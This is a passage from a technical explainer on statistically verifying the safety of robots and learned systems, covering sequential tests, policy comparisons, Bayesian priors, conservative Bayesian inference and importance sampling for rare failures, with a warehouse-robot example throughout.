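The actual error rates differ a little from the nominal ones because a collision usually carries Λ past the upper threshold rather than exactly to it. In the warehouse test, the chance of rejecting a robot at the acceptable rate is about 3.1%, and the chance of accepting one at the dangerous rate is about 5.1%. Wald's thresholds guarantee only that the sum of the two error rates does not exceed its intended value. An engineer who needs the chance of accepting a dangerous robot to stay below 5% can lower B to 1/20, which raises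 the minimum number of crossings from 1,961 to 1,995. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) reports an example with 10,000 simulated tests, in which nominal error rates of 20% and 10% were actually 17.5% and 8.2%.

### When the true rate lies in between

The range between the two chosen rates is the indifference region. Legay and Delahaye explain that the engineer agrees in advance to accept either verdict when the true rate falls in this range. Some gap is unavoidable because no test of practical length can reliably distinguish a robot just above the limit from one just below it.

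Wald's error limits do not apply inside the region, and tests there tend to be long. A robot with a true rate of 0.001, exactly the operator's limit, would be accepted about 62% of the time. Its test would take about 4,900 crossings on average, and roughly a quarter of these tests would run longer than the fixed-size test. Huffman (1980) studied a variant, the 2-SPRT, that nearly minimises the worst-case average length.

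Passing this test therefore supports a collision rate below 0.002, not the operator's claim of a rate below 0.001. To test that claim, the engineer has to set the dangerous rate at 0.001. If the acceptable rate stays at 0.0005, the minimum rises to 5,885 collision-free crossings, and each collision adds about 1,385 more. A report that gives a sequential test's error rates but not its indifference region therefore leaves out the most important information.

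### Tests that remain valid at any time

Wald's test has a fixed stopping rule, but in practice testing may end early because a project runs out of money, or continue because a manager asks for another thousand runs after seeing the results. A newer family of tests remains valid whatever the reason for stopping, and is easiest to understand as a series of bets.

Imagine that the engineer starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the robot's collision rate is 0.001 or higher. Each collision-free crossing multiplies the money by 0.9995/0.999, a gain of about 0.05%, and each collision halves it. If the true rate is 0.001, the average multiplier is

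0.999 · (0.9995/0.999) + 0.001 · 0.5 = 1

so the bet is fair, and at any higher rate it loses money on average. A result called Ville's inequality limits how lucky a gambler can be in such a game. The probability that the money *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1/20. The engineer can therefore look after every crossing, and if the money reaches $20, can reject the dangerous hypothesis with a 5% error rate.

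The multipliers in this example are likelihood ratios for 0.0005 against 0.001, so the bet is closely related to Wald's test. Without collisions, it takes 5,987 crossings to reach $20. The engineer could instead stake everything on there being no collisions and reach $20 in 2,995 crossings, the same number as in the zero-failure test, but a single collision would lose all the money. With the original bet, the engineer needs about twice as many crossings but can recover from a collision.

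The same idea gives a range for the collision rate. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value. With ordinary confidence intervals, the 95% applies to each one separately. To build a confidence sequence, the engineer bets against every possible collision rate at once and keeps each rate in the interval until the money from betting against it reaches $20. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) does something similar for p-values, which measure how surprising the data would be if there were no real effect.

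This freedom has a cost. A simple confidence sequence that spreads its bets evenly over all rates from 0 to 1 gives an upper limit of about 1 in 270 after 3,000 collision-free crossings, while the fixed-size test gives 1 in 1,000. Betting more on very low rates would narrow the gap, at the cost of looser limits if collisions do occur. Bibaut, Kallus and Lindon (2022), in *Near-Optimal, Near-Calibrated, Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences*, describe a similar trade-off. Sequences that make few assumptions tend to be too wide and slow to reach a decision, while those that assume a particular distribution can be too narrow in practice. (Some Bayesian tests also allow stopping at any time, but what they guarantee depends on the prior.)

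### Comparing two policies

Engineers often need to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. Both success rates are uncertain, but running both policies in the same conditions can remove some of the noise from the comparison.

Suppose the old controller fails to cross the aisle in time in 14% of crossings and the new one in 10% (illustrative figures). If each policy gets its own 500 random scenes, the standard error of the difference is

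√[(0.14 · 0.86 + 0.10 · 0.90) / 500] ≈ 2.1 percentage points

Now suppose that both policies face the same 500 scenes, and that both fail in 8% of them. The old controller alone fails in 6%, and the new one alone in 2%. The standard error falls to

√[(0.06 + 0.02 − 0.04²) / 500] ≈ 1.3 percentage points

Testing the two models on separate scenes would take about 2.7 times as many runs to reach the same precision as testing both on the same scenes. Reusing scenes is easy in a simulator but harder with a physical robot, because someone has to put every object back in the same place.

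Physical trials are also slow, so researchers often compare robot policies on only 10 to 60 of them. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) designed a sequential test for this situation, called STEP, in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* The tester first chooses an error limit and a maximum number of trials. A computer then works out which pairs of success counts should end the test at each point. It spreads the error limit evenly over the planned trials, so a 5% limit and a maximum of 500 trials allow an extra 0.01% risk of error at each trial. It makes the set of stopping results as large as this allowance permits in the worst case, when the policies are equally good. The tester then runs the two policies in turn until their success counts match a stopping result. If this doesn't happen by the maximum number of trials, the test gives no verdict.

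In simulations with a maximum of 500 trials, STEP kept to its 5% limit, while repeating an ordinary fixed-size test after every trial broke it. The results on robot tasks show how much the number of trials depends on the size of the difference:

| Task | Success rates compared | Maximum trials per policy | Trials per policy before STEP stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel (real robot) | 56% and 92% | 50, 200 or 500 | 19, 21 or 23 |
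| Clean up a spill (real robot) | 28% and 80% | 50, 200 or 500 | 8, 9 or 13 |
| Put a carrot on a plate (real robot) | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Put a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
| Put an aubergine in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stack cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The towel and spill results show that a high maximum adds very few trials when the difference is large. The carrot task is more typical of close competition between good policies. A second comparison on that task, 59% against 68%, was also undecided after 100 trials, and Snyder and colleagues calculated that settling either comparison would require a maximum of about 500. Many published rankings of robot policies must therefore rest on differences that were tested with too few trials to establish them.

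Comparisons with STEP also suggest that keeping the option of continuing forever can require more trials. On the towel task, a betting-based test stopped after 20 trials, about the same as STEP, but on the cube task it needed 329 trials, compared with 225 for STEP. Over the three simulated tasks, STEP used 392 trials per policy in total, compared with 554 and 578 for two earlier sequential methods.

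The 50 towel trials for each policy used only five starting arrangements, each repeated ten times, so they are weak evidence about any others.

### Giving partial credit

A robot that completes nine-tenths of a task and one that never moves both score zero on a pass-or-fail test. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a betting test, N-SCORE, for any score between 0 and 1. After each pair of trials, the tester multiplies the money by

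1 + ξ · (new policy's score − old policy's score)

The tester uses the results so far to set the stake ξ, a number between 0 and 1, before seeing the next pair. If the new policy is no better on average, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies and the tester can stop at $20. With a stake of 0.5, the tester would pass $20 after 14 pairs if the new policy kept scoring 0.8 and the old one 0.3. Both policies can face the same scene because the argument uses only the average difference between their scores.

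The paper's statement of this guarantee contains the same slip as Younes and Simmons's. The proof limits the chance of declaring a policy better when it is not.

The main experiment reused data on ten household tasks. It compared policies pretrained on many tasks and then adapted to one against policies trained only on that task. The fixed-size design had 200 simulated runs per policy on each of five tasks and 50 real runs per policy on each of the other five. The table shows how much sequential testing reduced the number of runs, counting an undecided comparison as a full batch.

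| Score used | Saving in simulation (of 2,000 runs) | Saving on real robots (of 500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 25–35% | 16–25% |
| Partial credit | About 70% | About 45% |

These percentages depend on the size of the original batch, which was arbitrary, and a smaller batch would have made the savings smaller. The gain from partial credit is more convincing because it also appears when sequential tests are compared with each other. On two of the real tasks, N-SCORE with partial credit reached a decision after 29 trials per policy (cutting an apple) and 36 trials per policy (clearing litter), while 50 pass-or-fail trials were not enough to decide either comparison. An older betting test used slightly fewer real trials in total than N-SCORE, 260 compared with 286.

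Partial credit also changes the comparison from how often each policy succeeds to how much of the task it completes on average. A policy that always completes 70% of a task has a higher average score than one that finishes it 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing, but the first policy never succeeds.

### Ranking several policies

Seven policies make 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good and the 21 tests were independent, testing each pair at a 5% error rate would give a 66% chance of finding at least one false difference. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate. The simplest way to control it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. Each of the 21 tests then uses an error rate of 0.24% instead of 5%, so it needs much more evidence to show a difference.

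Holm's method uses more of the error limit. With three comparisons and a 5% limit, the first decision must meet a threshold of 1.67%, the second 2.5% and the third 5%. The thresholds can rise because each difference correctly found leaves fewer comparisons that could produce a false one.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of recycling with N-SCORE. The method divides the error limit among pairs of policies, and once a pair is decided, its share goes to the others. It also favours trials of policies whose undecided comparisons have the largest shares. The tester can stop at any time and get a partial ranking that leaves unresolved pairs tied. Predictions from a simulator can set the initial shares, and bad predictions increase the number of trials needed but don't weaken the guarantee.

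The experiments used a family-wise limit of 10%. In the best case, AnyRank ranked four policies from RoboArena, a shared benchmark of real robot trials, with about half as many trials as a sequential Bonferroni method. The savings were smaller in synthetic tests with up to 5,000 trials per policy, where AnyRank needed 3,259 trials instead of 5,191 to rank ten policies and 1,554 instead of 1,683 to rank five. Good predictions helped only slightly, reducing the trials needed on a towel-folding task from 204 to 195.

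With seven RoboArena policies, AnyRank put four in order but could not separate the other three from each other, even with all the available data. The benchmark's own leaderboard uses a Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise preferences into scores and always produces a full ranking. Its order for the middle policies changed between 2,450 and 5,106 trials. More data will not always correct such a ranking, because a policy can win most of its comparisons and still have a lower average score. Badithela and colleagues give the example of a policy that scores 1 in 70% of runs and 0 in the rest. It averages 0.7, yet it wins 70% of comparisons against a policy that always scores 0.8 or 0.9.

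AnyRank tests both directions of each comparison at the full error limit, so its error bound doubles if two policies are exactly equal. Badithela and colleagues consider exact equality very unlikely, but it could happen if a software update leaves a policy's behaviour unchanged. Halving the error limit at the start removes the problem.

### When to fix the number of runs

Sequential tests reduce the number of runs, but this doesn't always save much time or money. *Asymptotically Optimal Multistage Hypothesis Tests* points out that n single experiments often cost much more than one experiment of size n. An engineer who can simulate 6,000 crossings overnight on many computers gains little by stopping at 3,400. Parallel runs also make it easier to misapply a sequential test. A collision ends a crossing early, so an engineer who counts results as they arrive will see the collisions first. The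 engineer should instead count results in the order the runs started.

A few planned checks are a reasonable compromise. In an example from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a medical trial with a single analysis at the end needs 168 patients. The maximum rises to 200 with five analyses and 220 with ten, but the trial may end much sooner.

Sometimes the sample size is already fixed, because the runs are in a log or the benchmark has a set list of questions. A fixed-size test is also better when the engineer wants to know the size of an effect, since a test that stops on a good result tends to overestimate it. In the same chapter's simulated trials of a treatment with a true effect of 0.35 and up to ten analyses, the average estimate was 0.53 among trials with a significant result and 0.45 across all trials. A robot that passes a sequential test early will usually look safer than it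 is, so the engineer should not report its observed collision rate as an unbiased estimate.

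## Using prior knowledge in Bayesian verification

The zero-failure test takes 2,995 collision-free crossings, whether the warehouse robot is an untried prototype or a small revision of a model with years of safe service. Bayesian methods let the engineer take such background knowledge into account. They also require a prior, and when failures are rare, the choice of prior can affect the result as much as the tests do. (As before, all figures about the warehouse robot are illustrative.)

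### Updating a beta prior

Let p be the robot's collision probability per crossing. The most common prior for p is a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

prior density ∝ pᵃ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of k collisions in n independent crossings is proportional to pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions:

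posterior density ∝ pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

The posterior is also a beta distribution, so the engineer only has to add the number of collisions to a and the number of clean crossings to b. The posterior mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n). The probability that the collision rate is below a limit is the area under the posterior curve to the left of that limit, which standard software can compute.

A uniform prior, with a = b = 1, is one way to express ignorance about the rate. After n clean crossings, the probability that the rate is below 0.001 is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ⁺¹. This reaches 95% at 2,994 crossings, one fewer than in the zero-failure test. Many statisticians prefer the Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, because it leads to the same conclusions whatever scale the engineer uses for the rate. Others spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100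 is as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

| Prior | Probability before testing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Clean crossings needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.1% | 2,994 |
| Jeffreys | 2% | About 1,920 |
| Even over orders of magnitude, from 1 in a million to 1 | 50% | About 770 |

All three priors are meant to represent a lack of knowledge, yet one requires almost four times as many crossings as another. The differences shrink once the data include failures. With ten collisions, the uniform prior requires about 17,000 crossings in total and the Jeffreys prior about 16,300.

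A prior can also contain real knowledge, and the formula shows how much weight the prior has. A beta prior with a = 1 and b = 2,995 is equivalent to a uniform prior updated on 2,994 clean crossings, so it meets the 95% requirement before the robot has made any test crossings.

### Bayes factors as a stopping rule

Statistical model checking often has to decide only whether a failure rate is above or below a limit. Jha, Clarke and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Model Checking Biological Systems*, published the first algorithm that does this with a sequential Bayesian test, in 2009. For the warehouse robot, it would work as follows:

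1. Choose a prior, the limit of 0.001 and a stopping threshold T greater than 1.
2. Simulate one crossing and check whether it satisfies the property.
3. Calculate the Bayes factor B. This is the probability of the results so far if the collision rate is below the limit, divided by their probability if it is above. Each probability is an average over the rates on that side of the limit, weighted by the prior.
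4. Accept the robot if B exceeds T, reject it if B falls below 1/T, and otherwise return to step 2.

The Bayes factor equals the posterior odds that the robot meets the limit divided by the prior odds. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a Bayes factor of 19 gives a posterior probability of 95%.

*Statistical Model Checking for Biological Applications* (Zuliani, 2014) explains that Wald's sequential test is the special case of the Bayesian test in which each hypothesis specifies a single rate and the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand. The Bayesian test needs no indifference region, but the number of runs it takes still grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance between the true rate and the limit.

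Jha and colleagues compared the two tests on three models of cell biochemistry, after adjusting Wald's sequential probability ratio test to have about the same chance as the Bayesian test of accepting each hypothesis. The Bayesian test needed fewer runs on two of the models and usually fewer on the third. An estimation method in PRISM, a widely used model checker, needed 92,042 runs every time. In a robotics example, *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\** (Das and Prabhakar, 2022) tested whether two robots moving at random on a grid would collide with less than a given probability. The Bayesian test again took fewer runs than Wald's test, and changing the beta prior made little difference to how long it took.

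These savings come with a weaker guarantee. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2013) proves that the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 1/T for any prior. But this chance is averaged over the prior, so the error rate for a particular robot can be far higher.

With a uniform prior, the Bayes factor for the warehouse claim passes 19 after only 18 clean crossings. Unsafe collision rates average about 50% under this prior, and 18 clean crossings are overwhelming evidence against a rate that high, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 500, which is twice the limit. A robot with that rate has a 96% chance of completing 18 crossings without a collision. The posterior probability that the robot meets the limit has risen from 0.1%, but is still below 2%. Giving the two hypotheses equal prior probability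 would raise the posterior to 95% without any new evidence about the robot's safety.

With a uniform prior, Jha and colleagues' algorithm took only 99 runs to accept that a model of a yeast protein satisfies a property with probability at least 0.9999. Even if all 99 runs satisfied the property, the posterior probability of that claim is only about 1%. An engineer who wants to be 95% sure should therefore use the posterior probability itself to decide when to stop sampling, and report the prior too.

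### Stopping when an interval is narrow enough

Zuliani and colleagues also developed a method for estimating the probability instead of testing it against a limit. The user chooses the half-width of an interval and the posterior probability it should contain. After each run, the algorithm centres the interval on the posterior mean, shifting it if it would extend below 0 or above 1, and calculates the posterior probability inside it. The algorithm stops when this probability exceeds the chosen level.

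They compared it with a fixed-size method based on a Hoeffding-type bound. The Bayesian figures are averages over repeated simulations with a uniform prior:

| True probability | Half-width | Level | Bayesian runs | Hoeffding-type runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 99% | 258 | 23,026 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 99% | 16,582 | 23,026 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 99.999% | 23,385 | 5,756,463 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 99.999% | 4,877,844 | 5,756,463 |

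The very large savings near 0 and 1 come mostly from replacing Hoeffding's inequality with exact binomial probabilities, and the prior contributes little. An ordinary zero-failure test, which uses no prior, can show with 99% confidence in 228 runs that a failure rate is below 0.02, the full width of the first interval.

The effect of prior knowledge is easier to see in the hypothesis tests that Zuliani and colleagues ran on a fuel controller for a petrol engine with randomly failing sensors. The property was that the fuel flow never stays at zero for a full second during a 100-second run. In one test, with T = 1,000, a prior concentrated near the true probability reduced the number of runs from 710 to 255. In a harder case, such a prior reduced it only from 1,626 to 1,463. They obtained these priors by running their estimation algorithm on the same system, and even its coarsest setting took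 286 runs in the first case. Counting those runs would cancel most of the saving, so the experiment shows how much a good prior helps when it is already available.

Jha and colleagues also tried a misleading prior, which made their test less decisive but still usable. This is only mildly reassuring because the prior was weak. It had a = b = 2, which is equivalent to a uniform prior updated with one success and one failure. A seriously overconfident prior would do much more harm.

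### Assuming the worst about the rest of the prior

An engineer can rarely justify a complete prior. Suppose the warehouse engineer has good reason to be 90% sure that the collision rate is at most 1 in 10,000, but doesn't know how to distribute the other 10%. A beta prior distributes it automatically. With a = 1, putting 90% of the probability below 1 in 10,000 requires b to be about 23,000. This prior gives only about a 1 in 10 billion chance that the rate is above 1 in 1,000, so the robot would pass without any testing because of the shape of a curve that the engineer chose for convenience.

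Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. The engineer states only the belief that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with it and reports the least favourable result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that the least favourable prior puts all its probability on two failure rates.

Let L be the limit the robot must meet, t a stricter target and θ the engineer's belief, before testing, that the robot meets the target. If the test has no failures, the worst prior is easy to find:

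- The whole of θ sits at t, because a clean record is less likely at t than at any better rate.
- The remaining 1 − θ sits just above L, because a clean record is more likely there than at any other rate that breaks the limit.

No probability lies between t and L, since those rates also meet the limit and would help the robot's case. After n clean crossings, the posterior odds that the robot meets the limit are at least

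[θ / (1 − θ)] · [(1 − t) / (1 − L)]ⁿ

In the warehouse example, t is 0.0001 and L is 0.001, so each clean crossing multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009. A belief of 90% means starting odds of 9 to 1, and a posterior probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The test therefore has to multiply the odds by only 19/9, or about 2.11, which takes 830 clean crossings.

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. Zhao and colleagues took RAND's benchmark for human drivers as the limit and a death rate 100 times lower as the target. Someone who is 90% sure that the cars meet the target needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million, to be 95% sure that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The table shows how much the required mileage depends on the starting belief.

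| Belief that the target is met | Clean crossings (warehouse robot) | Miles without a death (cars) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 69 million |
| 50% | 3,270 | 273 million |
| 10% | 5,710 | 476 million |
| Zero-failure test, no prior | 2,995 | 275 million |

For the cars, the Bayesian calculation therefore reduces the required test miles only for people who start out believing there is a chance of about 50% or more that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. Someone who is already 95% sure needs no test miles. This prior belief takes the place of test miles and is much stronger than the claim under test, so the evidence for it needs at least as much scrutiny as the driving record.

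The method also cannot support a limit stricter than t, however long the clean record, because the stated belief does not rule out a true rate of exactly t.

After a failure, the result also depends on the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, which the engineer must state. This minimum is above zero because tyres burst and motors seize even if the software is perfect. In many cases, the worst prior then puts θ at the minimum, where a failure is least likely. If the minimum for the warehouse robot is 1 in a million, a single collision raises the required total from 830 crossings to about 7,660. With a minimum of 1 in 100,000, the total is about 5,400. A test that uses no prior and allows one collision needs about 4,740.

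Zhao and colleagues report a similar effect for cars. In an example with one death and a limit somewhat stricter than the human death rate, a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method with a 90% prior belief in safety requires 3.88 billion. A strong belief in safety shortens a test without failures, but can make the test much longer if a failure occurs.

They also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. The prior that gives the lowest probability of meeting a limit does not give the highest average failure rate, so using it to calculate that average produces an optimistic answer.

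### What could justify the belief

For conventional safety software, a belief of 90% might come from design reviews, proofs of correctness and the track record of similar products. Engineers cannot check a neural network's design against its requirements in the same way, so Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on a separate safety system that contains no machine learning. The warehouse robot could have a laser scanner that cuts power to the motors whenever something enters a fixed zone around it. The scanner's one job is simple enough for conventional methods to verify.

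This seems the most promising source, but the scanner must prevent nearly all collisions by itself. It might stop the robot from driving into a person but be unable to prevent a forklift from hitting the robot from the side. Its success rate also depends on the situations the learned controller puts the robot in, so a retrained controller that drives faster could make the same scanner less effective.

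The prior belief could also come from a track record. Zhao and colleagues propose finding what share of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe after long use. If 45 of 50 earlier robots with the same scanner had met the target, a belief of about 90% that a new one meets it would be reasonable. Few makers of learned systems have such a record, and showing that 50 robots each collide in fewer than 1 in 10,000 crossings takes a very large number of crossings.

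Simulation can add support, but only as far as the simulator matches the real aisle. The engineer must also avoid counting evidence twice. If the 90% belief is based on 10,000 simulated crossings, those crossings cannot also be counted as test results.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites published benchmarks as evidence about the lowest possible failure rate. One comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets found that even the best systems of the time still made errors. This supports a minimum above zero, but it doesn't help show that a new detector is close to that minimum. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars.

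### Logs that leave out the type of failure

A cautious prior can still give an overconfident answer if the test log leaves out important details. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor in a driverless car, which repeatedly decides whether to allow the planned movement or intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that a failure occurred, not which kind.

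The prior gives a 90% probability that the combined failure rate is at most 1.09 in 10 billion decisions, and it assumes that neither type of failure can be rarer than 1 in 10¹⁵. As long as the monitor has no failures, ignoring the failure types makes no difference. But suppose it makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, enough to support a given limit with 95% confidence, and then fails once. The analysis that ignores failure types requires roughly 10¹⁰ further correct decisions to restore that confidence, while the analysis that uses them requires about 10¹³, a thousand times as many.

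The difference arises because a good monitor might fail almost entirely in one way. If nearly all of its rare failures are missed dangers, a false alarm would be extremely surprising, and therefore strong evidence that the monitor is not good. An untyped log would record that false alarm only as a failure, which the prior allows for. If the assessor states a minimum for the combined failure rate but none for each type, the worst prior can give a good monitor a false-alarm rate of zero. A single false alarm then reduces the confidence to zero, and no amount of later success can restore it.

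The factor of a thousand is specific to this example, in which the claimed limit is less than 1% above the target. For the warehouse robot, the limit is ten times the target and the effect is much smaller. Suppose the robot can collide with shelves or with moving objects, and each type of collision has a minimum rate of 1 in 2 million. After one collision of known type, the required total is about 9,270 crossings, compared with 7,660 if the log does not record the type. But without separate minimum rates, no finite number of crossings is enough here either.

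Salako and Muhammad suggest handling incomplete logs by repeating the analysis for every possible division of the failures between the two types and reporting the lowest confidence. With two failures, the possibilities are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. This method can give a very pessimistic answer, so a better log is preferable where feasible.

They also relaxed the assumption that decisions are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence rises at first as successes accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes might mean only that the monitor has been operating in persistently easy conditions.

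### Learning part of the prior from related groups

When a test covers many similar groups, such as kinds of customer dispute or kinds of traffic scene, the data can supply part of the prior. A hierarchical model gives each group its own failure rate and treats these rates as draws from a shared distribution, which it estimates at the same time. A common version is

ln[pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)] = μ + uⱼ

where pⱼ is the failure rate in group j, μ sets the typical rate and uⱼ is that group's deviation from it. The deviations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the groups turn out to be alike, the estimate of σ is small and the model pulls their rates close together. If they differ a lot, σ is large and each group's estimate depends mainly on its own results.

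The effect is easier to calculate with a beta distribution. Suppose a support chatbot's failure rates on different kinds of dispute follow a beta distribution with a = 2 and b = 38, which has a mean of 5% (illustrative figures). The chatbot fails in 2 of 10 disputes about gift cards. The raw failure rate is 20%, but the estimate that also uses the other kinds of dispute is (2 + 2)/(40 + 10), or 8%. If it had failed in 40 of 200 gift card disputes, the estimate would be 17.5%, because the gift card data would outweigh the prior.

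In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released HiBayES, a framework and software package for this kind of analysis. It is designed for language model and AI agent evaluations that have a nested structure, such as repeated attempts at tasks grouped by subject area, and for cases with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. An ordinary analysis must either pool these results, which hides differences between tasks, or treat each task separately, which leaves very wide intervals. Bowyer and colleagues found that a Bayesian model of clustered questions had good coverage, which supports the hierarchical approach.

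The pull towards the average can be dangerous. If gift-card disputes really do fail 20% of the time, perhaps because the chatbot has outdated rules for them, the estimate of 8% will falsely reassure the operator. The prior treats the groups as similar, so an engineer who knows that one of them is different should model it separately. The engineer should also report both the mean and the upper end of each group's interval.

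With only a few groups, the method cannot estimate the variation between groups well. With three kinds of dispute, for example, the estimate of σ depends heavily on its prior, and so does any prediction for a fourth kind.

### The dispute over subjective priors

Critics of Bayesian verification object that a prior reflects the opinion of whoever chooses it, often someone who works for the company that wants to sell the robot. If that person chooses a strong enough prior in the robot's favor, the robot can meet the verification requirement without any testing.

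Zuliani and colleagues accept that the choice of prior is subjective but consider this a minor problem. They argue that simulated runs are easy to generate, a uniform prior works well in practice, and enough evidence will correct even a fairly bad prior. The exception they mention is a prior that gives some range of failure rates zero probability, since no evidence can raise that probability above zero.

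This defence works for their fuel controller, where failures were fairly common and simulation was fast, but not for rare failures or physical tests. If the robot actually collided in 1 of 500 crossings, the beta prior with b of about 23,000 would typically keep the posterior mean below 1 in 1,000 for about 22,000 crossings, including 44 collisions. Zhao and colleagues make the same criticism of fully specified priors and regard it as the main reason to use their conservative method instead.

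Defenders of priors reply that confidence intervals also involve judgement, because they depend on someone's choice of operational profile and on the assumption that runs are independent. A confidence interval also doesn't give the probability that this particular robot is safe, which the warehouse operator wants to know. That probability depends on how many candidate controllers are dangerous.

An outsider can check an operational profile against traffic records but has no comparable way to check an engineer's subjective probability. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal procedures for questioning experts, which analysts have used to assess nuclear risk. These procedures reveal the reasons for an expert's probability and reduce some known biases, but there may be no single correct probability to find.

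Conservative Bayesian inference narrows the disagreement to one or two numbers, such as the 90% belief and the minimum failure rate. Its worst-case prior is rather odd, because after a failure its exact form can depend on the test results, so nobody could have chosen it beforehand. Salako and Muhammad answer that the assessor does not have to believe this prior, which only needs to be consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs.

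Since people will still disagree about the starting belief, the engineer should report the result for a range of beliefs and give the evidence for each. After 830 clean crossings, the developer who started out 90% confident that the warehouse robot meets its limit can claim 95% confidence. A safety inspector who started at 50% can claim only about 68%, and would need another 2,440 clean crossings to reach 95%.

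## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

A prior can replace test runs only as far as someone can justify it. Engineers with a simulator can also estimate very low failure rates by sampling dangerous conditions far more often than they occur in use, then correcting the estimate for this oversampling. For a one-in-a-million failure, this can reduce the 100 million runs that plain simulation needs to thousands or even hundreds. But if the sampling misses one of the ways the model fails, the estimated rate can be far too low, with a narrow interval around it.

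### Importance sampling

Let g(x) be the probability density of conditions x under the operational profile. With fail(x) again 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the failure probability is

p = ∫ fail(x) · g(x) dx

In importance sampling, the engineer draws conditions from a different density, q(x), called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the integral unchanged:

p = ∫ fail(x) · [g(x) / q(x)] · q(x) dx

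So p is also the average, over draws from the proposal, of fail(x) times a weight w(x) = g(x)/q(x). The estimate from n runs is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ fail(xᵢ) · w(xᵢ)

If the proposal makes some conditions 1,000 times as likely as they are in use, a failure under those conditions counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every condition under which the model fails. Its variance is

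Var(p̂) = (1/n) · [∫ fail(x) · g(x)² / q(x) dx − p²]

which is zero for the proposal

q*(x) = fail(x) · g(x) / p

This ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in use. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) proves that a single run would then give the exact answer, because every weight equals p. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing p, but practical methods are designed to approximate it.

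A real proposal can fall short in two ways, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate by writing the variance of a single run, relative to p², as

(1 − r)/r + D/r

Here r is the share of runs that fail under the proposal, and D is the variance of the failing runs' weights divided by the square of their mean. The first term is large if the proposal still produces few failures, and the second is large if it produces them in the wrong proportions.

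### A worked example

Suppose a single number x describes the error of the warehouse robot's distance sensor during a crossing, x follows a standard normal distribution, and the robot hits a shelf whenever x exceeds 4.5. The failure probability is then 3.4 in a million, and plain sampling needs about 29 million runs to estimate it with a 10% relative standard error.

The engineer instead draws x from a normal distribution with mean 4.5 and the same variance, so that half of the runs fail. The weight is the ratio of the two bell curves:

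w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4.5)²/2) = exp(10.125 − 4.5x)

A failure at x = 4.5 counts as about 1/25,000 of a failure, and one at x = 5 as about 1/237,000. The integral in the variance formula equals exp(20.25) times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 9, or 7.03 × 10⁻¹¹. Dividing by p² and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 5.09 per run, so the engineer needs 5.09/0.1², or about 510 runs. Of the 5.09, 1 comes from the scarcity of failures and 4.09 from their unequal weights.

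### Missed failure regions

Suppose the robot can also fail in the opposite direction. When x is below −4.5, the sensor reports an obstacle as much closer than it is, the robot brakes hard, and a forklift runs into it from behind. The true failure rate is now 6.8 in a million. The proposal with mean 4.5 produces an x below −4.5 about once in 9 × 10¹⁸ runs, so in practice the engineer never sees this kind of collision. After 10,000 runs, the estimate will be about 3.4 in a million, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.25 to 3.55.

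The estimate is still unbiased in theory, because a run that did land below −4.5 would have a weight of more than 15 trillion, which over enough repetitions would make up the difference. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result: as failures get rarer, the true error of such a proposal grows exponentially, while the error the engineer calculates from the runs very probably stays modest.

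The usual check on a set of weighted runs is an effective sample size, here adjusted for unequal weights instead of for clusters. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) gives the standard formula:

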